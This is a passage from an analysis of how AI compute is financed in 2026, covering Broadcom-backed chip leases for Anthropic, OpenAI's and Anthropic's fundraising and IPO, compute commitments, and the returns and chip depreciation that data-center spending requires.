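The largest deal since then supports this view. On October 26, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom chips that another special-purpose company will lease to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* puts the senior debt, which is repaid first, at about $43.5 billion. Broadcom backs an equal amount by promising to make up lost value in the equipment, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*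 (2026).

That leaves about $19.5 billion without Broadcom's support, or 31% of the total, compared with 13% in June. Investors were evidently willing to take more risk on Anthropic itself, although the announcement implies that part of the $19.5 billion wasn't yet committed.

Broadcom had discussed a larger deal in August. Dina reported talks about $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt, only some of it guaranteed, and about $30 billion of junior debt. The final deal was smaller, and Broadcom supported all the senior debt, perhaps because lenders wanted more protection than it first offered. The August plan also included chips for other companies, so the smaller total isn't clear evidence that lenders refused to lend more.

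A bigger weakness in Epoch AI's argument is that it relies on a program that succeeded in raising its money. IEEE Techblog's *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* describes a program that hasn't yet done so. Wall Street firms pledged to mobilize $500 billion for Nvidia's customers and infrastructure projects, but the Wall Street Journal reported in November that they had put up nothing. They may still provide the money, but the pledge isn't yet evidence that it exists.

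Broadcom's credit also has a limit. Its two guarantees for Anthropic come to as much as $72.5 billion, more than the $66.7 billion of debt it had in May. The $42 billion of notes would add to this, although they may help pay for some of the same chips. Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow of $13.7 billion for the quarter to August 2, or about $55 billion a year. If its business stayed healthy, it could pay the full $72.5 billion from about 16 months of free cash flow.

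Broadcom would find much larger guarantees harder to cover. The AI XPV partners want to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Apollo (2026). If each gigawatt cost about as much as the first, the chips would cost roughly $690 billion. If Broadcom supported 69% of that, as it did in October, it would guarantee about $475 billion, or almost nine years of its current free cash flow.

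The real exposure would be lower, because Broadcom's obligations fall as tenants pay. Broadcom also expects to earn far more, projecting $230 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2028. If it kept 46% of that as free cash flow, as it did across the whole business in the August quarter, AI chips alone would generate $106 billion that year. But some of that revenue depends on the guarantees. Moody's, which considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time, and it had already done two in less than five months.

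The more serious risk is that Broadcom might have to pay when its own business is weak. About 45% of its revenue came from its five largest end customers in the quarter to May. It also had about $128 billion of purchase commitments, almost all due in fiscal 2027 and 2028. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might stop paying, other customers might cut their orders, and Broadcom would still owe its suppliers. Broadcom warns that backstops could increase its fixed obligations and reduce its financial flexibility.

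### If a tenant defaults later

The racks' value at default matters as much as Broadcom's credit. Suppose AI XPV repays its debt in equal yearly payments over five years, and the A1 debt carries the same interest rate as A2. Anthropic's rent would have to cover about $8.2 billion a year, and after two years AI XPV would still owe $21.9 billion, or 64% of the original debt. If Anthropic defaulted at that point and the racks sold for half their purchase price, the B lenders would lose about $2.9 billion and Broadcom would pay $1.7 billion. If the racks sold for a quarter of their purchase price, Broadcom would pay about $10.4 billion.

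These payments are far below the $29 billion maximum. While computing is scarce, Broadcom might find another tenant at a similar rent and lose little. But Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand was weak and many companies were selling used racks, so a price that looks pessimistic now could prove realistic.

Debt secured by chips could outlast its collateral if a new generation made the racks obsolete before the five years were up. Loans for buildings may well outlast the first set of chips, but the buildings can house newer ones. That protects lenders only if somebody pays for the new chips, and the next tenant will probably need to borrow for them too.

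### How supplier money could disappear

A company in financial trouble could lose access to its largest promised loan just as its bills rise sharply. Anthropic has told investors, KSL reports, that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately and limit its use of the $42 billion from Broadcom. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

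A change of strategy at Nvidia could affect many developers. The company has made 296 venture-capital investments since 2023, more than a third of them in 2026, according to PitchBook figures quoted by IEEE Techblog. Huang, who drove that strategy, resigned as chief executive in November, and his successor may be more selective. Young cloud companies would have more trouble replacing Nvidia's money than Alphabet or Amazon would, because those two can sell bonds.

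OpenAI's experience shows that a developer can still raise money when a supplier invests less than planned. When Nvidia cut its planned investment from $100 billion to $30 billion, OpenAI raised $110 billion, including Nvidia's share, and the round had reached $122 billion by the end of March. However, $80 billion of the first $110 billion came from Nvidia and Amazon, which both sell computing hardware or services. Other suppliers can replace one that loses interest, but not if falling demand makes them all cautious at once.

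The evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion for deals of tens of billions of dollars. The evidence is much weaker for deals of several hundred billion, because lenders still want a supplier to back most of the debt, and only a few companies are financially strong enough to do that.

### What lenders now ask for

Brill says investors in AI infrastructure are still willing to lend, but they increasingly want faster repayment, stronger lease protections, more safeguards on collateral, and finished buildings rather than construction projects.

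Faster repayment can reduce borrowing more than a higher interest rate does. A ten-year lease at $100 million a year supports a loan of $679 million at 7.75%. If the rate rises to 9.75%, the loan falls by about 8%, to $621 million. If the rate stays at 7.75% but lenders want their money back in seven years, the loan falls by 23%, to $525 million. The developer has to make up the difference with its own money or charge more rent. Lenders can therefore fund less construction without changing the interest rates that outsiders see.

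If lenders preferred finished buildings, that could matter even more. All five project companies building for Anthropic borrowed before construction started. If lenders had insisted on waiting until the buildings were finished, the developers would have needed about $15.2 billion in total from other sources, and any that couldn't raise their share couldn't have started building.

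## How OpenAI and Anthropic raise money and commit to compute

Lease deals and supplier guarantees work only while a tenant keeps paying, and the tenant is usually OpenAI or Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed compute contracts with a face value of $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft is third, with $70.9 billion.

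### Two ways of counting revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). An annualized figure scales up a short recent period, usually a month, to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than the revenue of any past year. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

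In September, many outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios later reported that this figure included the full value of sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer can report either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or $80 of revenue. Anthropic uses the first method, while OpenAI's $50 billion figure uses the second.

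Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is $68 billion at an annual rate. That is about level with OpenAI's $70 billion figure, though it looks far ahead if compared with OpenAI's $50 billion figure.

Anthropic's accounts are public, so its quarterly finances are easier to follow. The table, in billions of dollars, combines figures from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Rijo, Nolan and Tully, 2026) with Epoch AI's figure for third-quarter compute. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

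| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | nearly 10 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | about $1.70 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The operating loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, slightly more than in the second quarter.

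Anthropic's prospectus gives only a rough idea of what training costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. The second figure can't be for computing alone, because Anthropic's whole compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion. It is probably the entire research budget, including salaries. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from the compute expense leaves about $6.5 billion, and final training runs are only part of that.

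### OpenAI's plan to 2030

The compute a developer can afford in any period follows from a simple identity:

compute = revenue − other costs + new equity + new debt + cash drawn from reserves

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal showed $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, 43% more (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

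OpenAI's projected cash burn (negative free cash flow) for the same five years, however, fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. In the identity, that $278 billion has to come from shares, debt or reserves. Revenue from customers would then have to cover the other $578 billion of compute as well as every other cost.

That overstates what customers will pay by 2030, because partners finance much of the construction. If a cloud company builds a data center and OpenAI rents it for 15 years, the $278 billion excludes the rent due after 2030. Partners can make OpenAI's cash burn look smaller by borrowing the money themselves.

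The plan also assumes that OpenAI's revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. At that steady growth rate, revenue over the five years would total about $760 billion. Other costs would have to stay near $180 billion, or 24% of revenue, to produce the projected burn. If revenue grew 60% a year instead and OpenAI didn't cut spending, it would need about $470 billion in outside funding. Annualized revenue was roughly flat in the two months to November, so even 60% growth isn't assured.

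### The autumn funding round

OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed at the end of March 2026. It went back to investors in the autumn, first offering $30 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). In late October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and by its October 30 deadline for commitments it had cut the target to about $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell.

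Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers. OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Several American venture capital firms also planned to invest.

Reports of the outcome conflict. On November 12, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. But Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, wrote on December 2 that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion and had extended the round to raise the rest. The higher figure may include promises that investors hadn't yet signed. Either way, the round was unfinished five weeks after its deadline.

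The table shows how many months of spending different amounts would cover. The first row uses Brockman's figure of $50 billion for 2026, and the other two rows spread the July projections evenly over 60 months.

| Monthly cost | $11 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 compute bill, $4.2 billion | 2.6 months | 4.8 months | 7.2 months |
| Average planned bill to 2030, $14.3 billion | 0.8 months | 1.4 months | 2.1 months |
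| Average cash burn to 2030, $4.6 billion | 2.4 months | 4.3 months | 6.5 months |

The last row is the fairest measure, because investors need to cover only what customers don't. By that measure, OpenAI lost about two months of funding when the target fell from $30 billion to $20 billion. That alone wouldn't force it to abandon a training run, but the same difficulty raising money every year would, since the plan needs an average of about $56 billion of outside money a year.

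An 11% cut in OpenAI's valuation didn't bring in more buyers, which looks like rationing. But the cut may not have made its shares any cheaper relative to publicly traded stocks, because by October 30 the Nasdaq index had also fallen 7.8% from its record, and many AI stocks had fallen further.

### Anthropic's listing

Particle News reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of about $965 billion, just after its annualized revenue passed $47 billion. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It published the prospectus on October 26, four days before OpenAI's deadline.

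Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, a range given by Compton (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*. It sold about 980 million at $83. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic raises $81.3bn in IPO at $83 a share* (2026). Some reports give other totals because they include private placements and additional share sales. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, values the company at $1.5 trillion at the IPO price.

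At the middle of the price range, the planned offering would have raised about $61 billion. Investors paid $20 billion more than that, and $20 billion is as much as OpenAI was trying to raise in total. They were still less enthusiastic than some had predicted. In October, Tully described an anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion and expected the offering to raise another $100 billion. The share price has been volatile since the offering, and Fortune reported that it was about 45% above the offer price on December 4.

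Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If the company itself sold all the extra shares, the offering added about $79 billion before fees. The total, roughly $225 billion, would cover more than five years of compute at the third-quarter rate of spending.

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, so customers were funding its training. The reserves matter mainly because they let Anthropic sign contracts for computing it can't yet afford from revenue, since suppliers and lenders can see that it can pay for a few years.

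Anthropic's next expansion may use up cash faster. It has told investors about Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, which it expects to replace expensive short-term rentals. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centers. Tully notes that in some cases Anthropic will buy the chips and other equipment, around 80% of a data center's cost, and put them in buildings that others operate. It would then need the money upfront, as a hyperscaler does.

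### How firm Anthropic's commitments are

Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion on November 2 and at about $900.9 billion eight days later. Nearly all of this is for compute and infrastructure, and the payments run over about two decades. Anthropic can exit some of these contracts but not others. The table lists the largest items, using terms from AIStockWire and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

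| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
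| Leases not yet started | about $451.2 billion | some allow termination or depend on the landlord's financing or permits |

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. Anthropic owes this whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A late data center delays the payments as well as the computing capacity. Spread evenly over the remaining years, the payments would be about $35 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise.

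Counting other agreements, AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Most of the remaining roughly $165 billion is presumably for chip leases, such as the $125.2 billion lease with Broadcom.

The SpaceXAI contract commits Anthropic to far less than the headline figure of $120.5 billion. When SpaceX first disclosed the contract in May, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to Inter Capital. The payments should now reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The non-cancelable periods of the two agreements end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could be out of both by about the end of June. Seven months at the full rate, from December through June, would cost about $22 billion, less than a fifth of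 the headline figure.

At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceXAI's computing would cost Anthropic $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter. The contract lets Anthropic cut this spending quickly if revenue is lower than expected. It also lets SpaceXAI, which trains competing models, take back a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity within three months.

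The total excludes some expected spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments. A week earlier, the prospectus had a similar item of $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic left that item out of the commitments table because the amount depends on delivery, prices and how it uses the chips.

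Anthropic has committed to spend far more on compute than its customers have committed to spend with Anthropic. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can reduce their spending or leave with little or no notice. In June, its customers' remaining contracts were worth about $10.8 billion, or 2.4% of the value of Anthropic's non-cancelable compute contracts. Anthropic is trying to close this gap by offering lower prices to customers who accept fixed minimums over several years, but it then has to sell more computing to cover the same bills.

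OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has no public prospectus. Its largest contracts are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, so the terms may be as strict as Anthropic's or much looser. All of Oracle's contracts in the count are with OpenAI, so Oracle's lenders depend on terms that aren't public, though the lenders may know them.

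### Supplier money that depends on growth

Anthropic can also call on suppliers for more capital, subject to conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Google can postpone some of this funding if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. The available amount also falls by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Amazon may provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

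Broadcom's $42 billion of notes pay chip rent directly, so Anthropic receives no cash from them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts set interest at 9%, or 13% for notes Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. After five years at 9%, $1 billion of rent paid this way would become a debt of $1.56 billion.

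Together these arrangements offer up to $77 billion, close to the $81.3 billion raised in the public offering. Google's money depends partly on revenue, so Anthropic could lose access to it when customers are spending less. The notes would still be available in some kinds of trouble, but at a higher rate. Cash from selling shares has no such conditions, so it protects Anthropic's training budget better than the same amount of conditional funding.

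These suppliers have little say over the budget as shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Google and Amazon can still influence spending by deciding how much capacity to deliver and whether to release the next installment.

### A limit on OpenAI or on the industry?

Investors had probably not reached the limit of what they would put into frontier developers when OpenAI fell short, because Anthropic's offering succeeded less than three weeks after OpenAI's deadline. Anthropic sold 155 million more shares than planned, at a price above the top of its range. The extra $20 billion was more than twice the $9 billion that OpenAI was still missing on the lower count.

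Investors preferred Anthropic even though its shares cost more relative to revenue. Counting partners' sales in full for both companies, OpenAI asked investors to pay about 18 times annualized revenue, and Anthropic's buyers paid about 22 times. Anthropic's revenue had grown 47% in a quarter, and it was making an adjusted profit. OpenAI's revenue was barely growing in the autumn, and its adjusted third-quarter loss exceeded its revenue. Investors could also read Anthropic's accounts in detail and sell its shares the next day. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so buyers of its private shares may have to wait a year or more to sell.

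The two sales were linked, though. OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed because they draw on similar investors, according to Reuters reporting cited by Dina. Some of those investors probably held money back for Anthropic. If so, OpenAI fell short partly because the two companies were competing for limited money, even if there was enough for one record offering. Many of the investors had also bought OpenAI shares in the spring and may not have wanted more.

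In 2026, OpenAI's two rounds, Anthropic's May round and Anthropic's public offering raised about $280 billion in total, as much as OpenAI expects to burn in five years. OpenAI's trouble is therefore good evidence of a limit on funding for one company with slow growth and large losses, but weak evidence of a limit for the industry at its current size. The 2026 total doesn't prove that investors would supply $280 billion every year, or double that amount.

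OpenAI's own listing will be a better test, since buyers will see full accounts and be able to sell their shares. If OpenAI has to accept a much lower price while Anthropic can still issue stock easily, the problem is specific to OpenAI. If neither company can sell shares except at a steep discount, investors will have started to limit the whole industry, and both companies' training budgets will depend on what customers pay.

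## What returns the spending needs, and how companies defend it to shareholders

However a data center is financed, its customers eventually have to pay for it. Their payments must cover the equipment as it loses value, the cost of running it, and a return for whoever put up the money:

required yearly revenue = capex ÷ useful life + operating costs + cost of capital × money invested

### What $1 trillion of capex has to earn

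Suppose companies spend $1 trillion in the same proportions as Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter, 65% on servers and networking and 35% on data centers. If the servers last six years and the buildings 20, the servers lose about $108 billion of value a year and the buildings $17.5 billion. A 10% cost of capital adds $100 billion a year. The table, in billions of dollars, also shows what happens if the servers last only three years or if investors require the 15% return that Wachter and Wachter assume.

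| Case | Lost value per year | Cost of capital | Revenue needed before operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year servers, 10% cost of capital | 126 | 100 | 226 |
| Three-year servers, 10% cost of capital | 234 | 100 | 334 |
| Six-year servers, 15% cost of capital | 126 | 150 | 276 |

Halving the life of the servers costs about twice as much as raising the cost of capital by half.

These first-year figures slightly overstate what the owners need in later years, because the formula still applies 10% to the original $1 trillion after customers have paid some of it back. If the owners recovered their money in equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, they would need about $190 billion a year with servers that last six years and just over $300 billion with servers that last three.

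Revenue must also cover operating costs. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the cash cost of running an H100 at about $0.40 an hour. If the chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and customers use it 70% of the time, running it costs 6% of the purchase price a year. At that rate, $650 billion of servers would cost about $40 billion a year to run. This figure includes rent for data-center space, which overlaps with the cost of the buildings, but excludes staff, sales and the training of new models.

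The companies also plan to repeat this spending every year. After five years of $1 trillion budgets, the equipment would need to bring in about $1 trillion a year before operating costs, even though the capital charge falls as equipment loses value. Analysts expect budgets of about that size. *The Price of Intelligence* (S&P Global, 2026) reports a consensus forecast that the five hyperscalers will spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030. Not all of that spending is for AI. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI share of about 75% for 2026, which would lower the requirement to roughly $750 billion a year.

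Published estimates of the revenue needed vary just as widely. The investment newsletter *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So* cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that a 10% return would require $650 billion in new yearly revenue. *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026) cites the consulting firm Bain, which estimates that breaking even would require $2 trillion a year by 2030 and expects only $1.2 trillion even if customers adopt AI very quickly.

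### How much AI revenue there is now

If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $50 for computing, the two companies report $150 in sales, but the customer has spent only $100. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* removed this double counting and found that filings and executives' disclosures could support $63 billion to $73 billion of AI revenue as of May 2026. This is a minimum, because many companies don't report their AI sales separately.

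Revenue has grown quickly since. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were taking in about $138 billion a year, counting sales through partners in full for both. This total excludes AI products sold by Microsoft, Google and others, but data center owners don't receive all of it because the developers need part of it for salaries and other costs.

Comparing today's revenue with the $226 billion is also slightly unfair, because much of the equipment in a $1 trillion budget isn't running yet. It is fairer to compare revenue with the depreciation of equipment already in use. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports the analyst Azeem Azhar's estimate that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of depreciation.

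That left $4 billion for electricity, staff and investors. If the equipment had the same mix of servers and buildings as the example above, it originally cost about $670 billion, and a 10% return on that would be nearly $17 billion a quarter. A 10% return on its depreciated value would be lower, but probably still more than $4 billion. So early in the year the industry was covering its depreciation but not yet earning its cost of capital, and even whether it covered depreciation depends on how long the chips last.

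### How long a chip keeps earning

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before 2008, says the large technology companies assume too long a useful life for their chips. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). He argues that Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months, which makes the previous one less valuable well before the accounts show it.

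Microsoft, Alphabet and the AI cloud company CoreWeave spread the cost of servers over six years, and Meta uses five and a half. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. theCUBE Research lists shorter schedules for two smaller AI clouds, with Lambda at five years and Nebius at four.

A shorter depreciation schedule lowers early profits but not the cash a chip brings in, so the $334 billion figure applies only if the chips actually stop earning after three years. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) separates the depreciation schedule from the cash the chips bring in, and also considers how much a company must spend just to keep up with competitors. He argues that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays off.

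Chips rarely wear out quickly. Zeoli cites records from one American supercomputing center, whose operators replaced 0.36% of their A100 chips and 0.82% of their H100s each year. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% comes from a Meta training run and is based on interruptions to the job, most of which a restart could fix.

Rental prices are a better guide to a chip's economic life, and they have fallen and then recovered in part. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts had dropped to $1.70 by October 2025 but were back at $2.35 by March 2026. In September, the rate on the trading platform Ornn was $3.28, up 22% in a month, because buyers who couldn't get newer chips were renting old ones (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). Customers in another index paid less, $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With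 Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which put the median advertised price in mid-October at $3.53.

Small differences in rent greatly change the return on a chip. With Zeoli's costs, a $40,000 chip that rents for $2.35 an hour nets about $12,000 a year, which is an annual return of about 20% over six years. At $1.70 an hour the return falls to about 5%, and if the chip rents at $2.35 for only three years, the owner doesn't recover the $40,000. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimated that a data center full of newer Nvidia racks could repay its cost in around one year at on-demand prices. Few owners can count on renting out all their capacity at those prices, which are usually the highest and can fall quickly, as the H100's did.

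Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, long enough ago to test Burry's claim. It rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10 at launch but still well above its running cost. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes a contract under which customers will rent these chips into 2029. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that a second-hand A100 sold for $1,900 in March 2026, 84% below its original price. A six-year schedule would have written off about 97% by then, slightly understating the chip's value. The V100, two years older, had lost 99.4% of its value and sold for $60.

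This evidence counts strongly against a three-year life for chips bought up to 2023. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, published in October 2025 by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that faster new chips make three-year-old ones obsolete even if they still work, but evidence from the rental market has so far contradicted this.

The evidence is weaker for the chips companies are buying now. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that its computing was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would stay short at least through Nvidia's fiscal 2028. If she is right, old chips will keep earning money until then. But Nvidia has an interest in predicting strong demand because it sells the chips, and the servers bought in 2026 are supposed to earn money until 2032. There will also be far more of the new chips than there were A100s, so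 their owners will need to find many more customers for old hardware.

Even if six years is the correct depreciation period, the accounts can still make profits look too high. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, points out that depreciation starts only when equipment enters service. If chips wait 18 months for a building to be finished, a six-year schedule ends seven and a half years after the purchase, according to *上游订单爆表、下游不计代价！“大空头”查诺斯* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

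Zeoli worries that chips earn most of their money early while companies charge the same depreciation every year. An H100 bought in late 2023 netted $32,500 in its first year and should net about $12,000 in its sixth, with depreciation of $6,667 in both. A fast-growing company has mostly young chips, so its margins look high. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 29% of a fleet's net cash when the fleet grows 75% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. Slower spending would therefore reduce reported margins even if every chip stayed rented. But the model relies on the unusual rents of 2023. A chip rented out at the low prices of October 2025 has earned more since, so the effect may be smaller for later purchases.

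### Models lose value much faster than chips

Customers can leave a trained model as soon as a better one appears, even though the model itself doesn't wear out. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly customers leave on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. They combined weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 with each version's price and test scores.

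A frontier version typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. Developers kept old versions available for a median of 16 months, by which time nearly all their value had gone.

Zhang and colleagues explain the speed with a simple relationship:

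yearly rate of loss = buyers' sensitivity to capability × (1 − the version's own share) × yearly capability growth of rivals

They estimate a sensitivity of 2.74 and capability growth of 1.03 a year, both measured against the typical spread in capability between models. A new frontier version has on average 1.6% of the market, so its share declines at a rate of 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03, or about 2.8 a year. A share that shrinks continuously at that rate falls by 94% in a year. The formula also predicts the differences between uses fairly well. A version loses half its share in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play.

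Revenue fell much less than share because total spending on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year. Versions still on sale at the end of that year were earning only 8% less than before. If spending had grown only as fast as the largest developers, the drop would have been 67% to 78%. OpenRouter's customers also switch models more easily than large companies that have built their systems around one, so the averages probably overstate how fast models lose value with big corporate buyers.

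None of this shortens the life of a chip, because the same server can run the next model, but it does affect how much a developer has to earn. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60% margin, a model version needs annualized revenue of about 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within a month of launch. For a $500 million training run, that is $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion, a small fraction of Anthropic's current revenue. If the version also has to repay nine times as much in experiments and other research, as OpenAI's 2024 ratio would suggest, the total cost rises to $5 billion and the revenue needed to $13 billion to $16 billion. Some of that research carries over to later models, so any single version has less to repay. But the industry can't treat training as a one-time cost, because somebody has to keep paying for new models if its data centers are to stay full.

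### What the companies tell shareholders

Amazon makes the most specific forecast. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, expects its cloud division, AWS, to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. AWS revenue grew 39% in the third quarter, to $46.0 billion, and Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) gives the division's operating income as $17.8 billion, up from $11.4 billion. Reaching $1 trillion from today's annualized revenue of $184 billion would take growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten.

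A rough calculation shows why this could satisfy investors, though the return also depends on AWS's margin and capex. Two years of 40% growth would add about $177 billion of yearly revenue. At AWS's current operating margin of 39%, that would add $68 billion a year in profit. If AWS keeps spending at its third-quarter rate, its capex over the two years would be about $410 billion, and the extra profit would be a return of nearly 17% before tax. But if AWS's margin fell to 25%, which rising depreciation could cause, the extra profit would be only $19 billion, a return of less than 5%. Amazon also expects to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, which would lower both returns.

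Jassy told analysts that AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He said that spreading the capex over 25 years might be more convenient, but that waiting would mean missing the opportunity, and that "we can fund this plan".

Amazon supports its forecast with its backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but Amazon hasn't yet delivered. The AWS backlog has more than doubled in a year to $578 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), which is a little over three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments, by contrast, is money that Alphabet owes.

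The companies also argue that they can't build fast enough to meet demand. Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers are "gobbling it up", D'Innocenzio reports. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", Chittum reports. Rising rents for old chips support this account, and those prices come from outside the companies.

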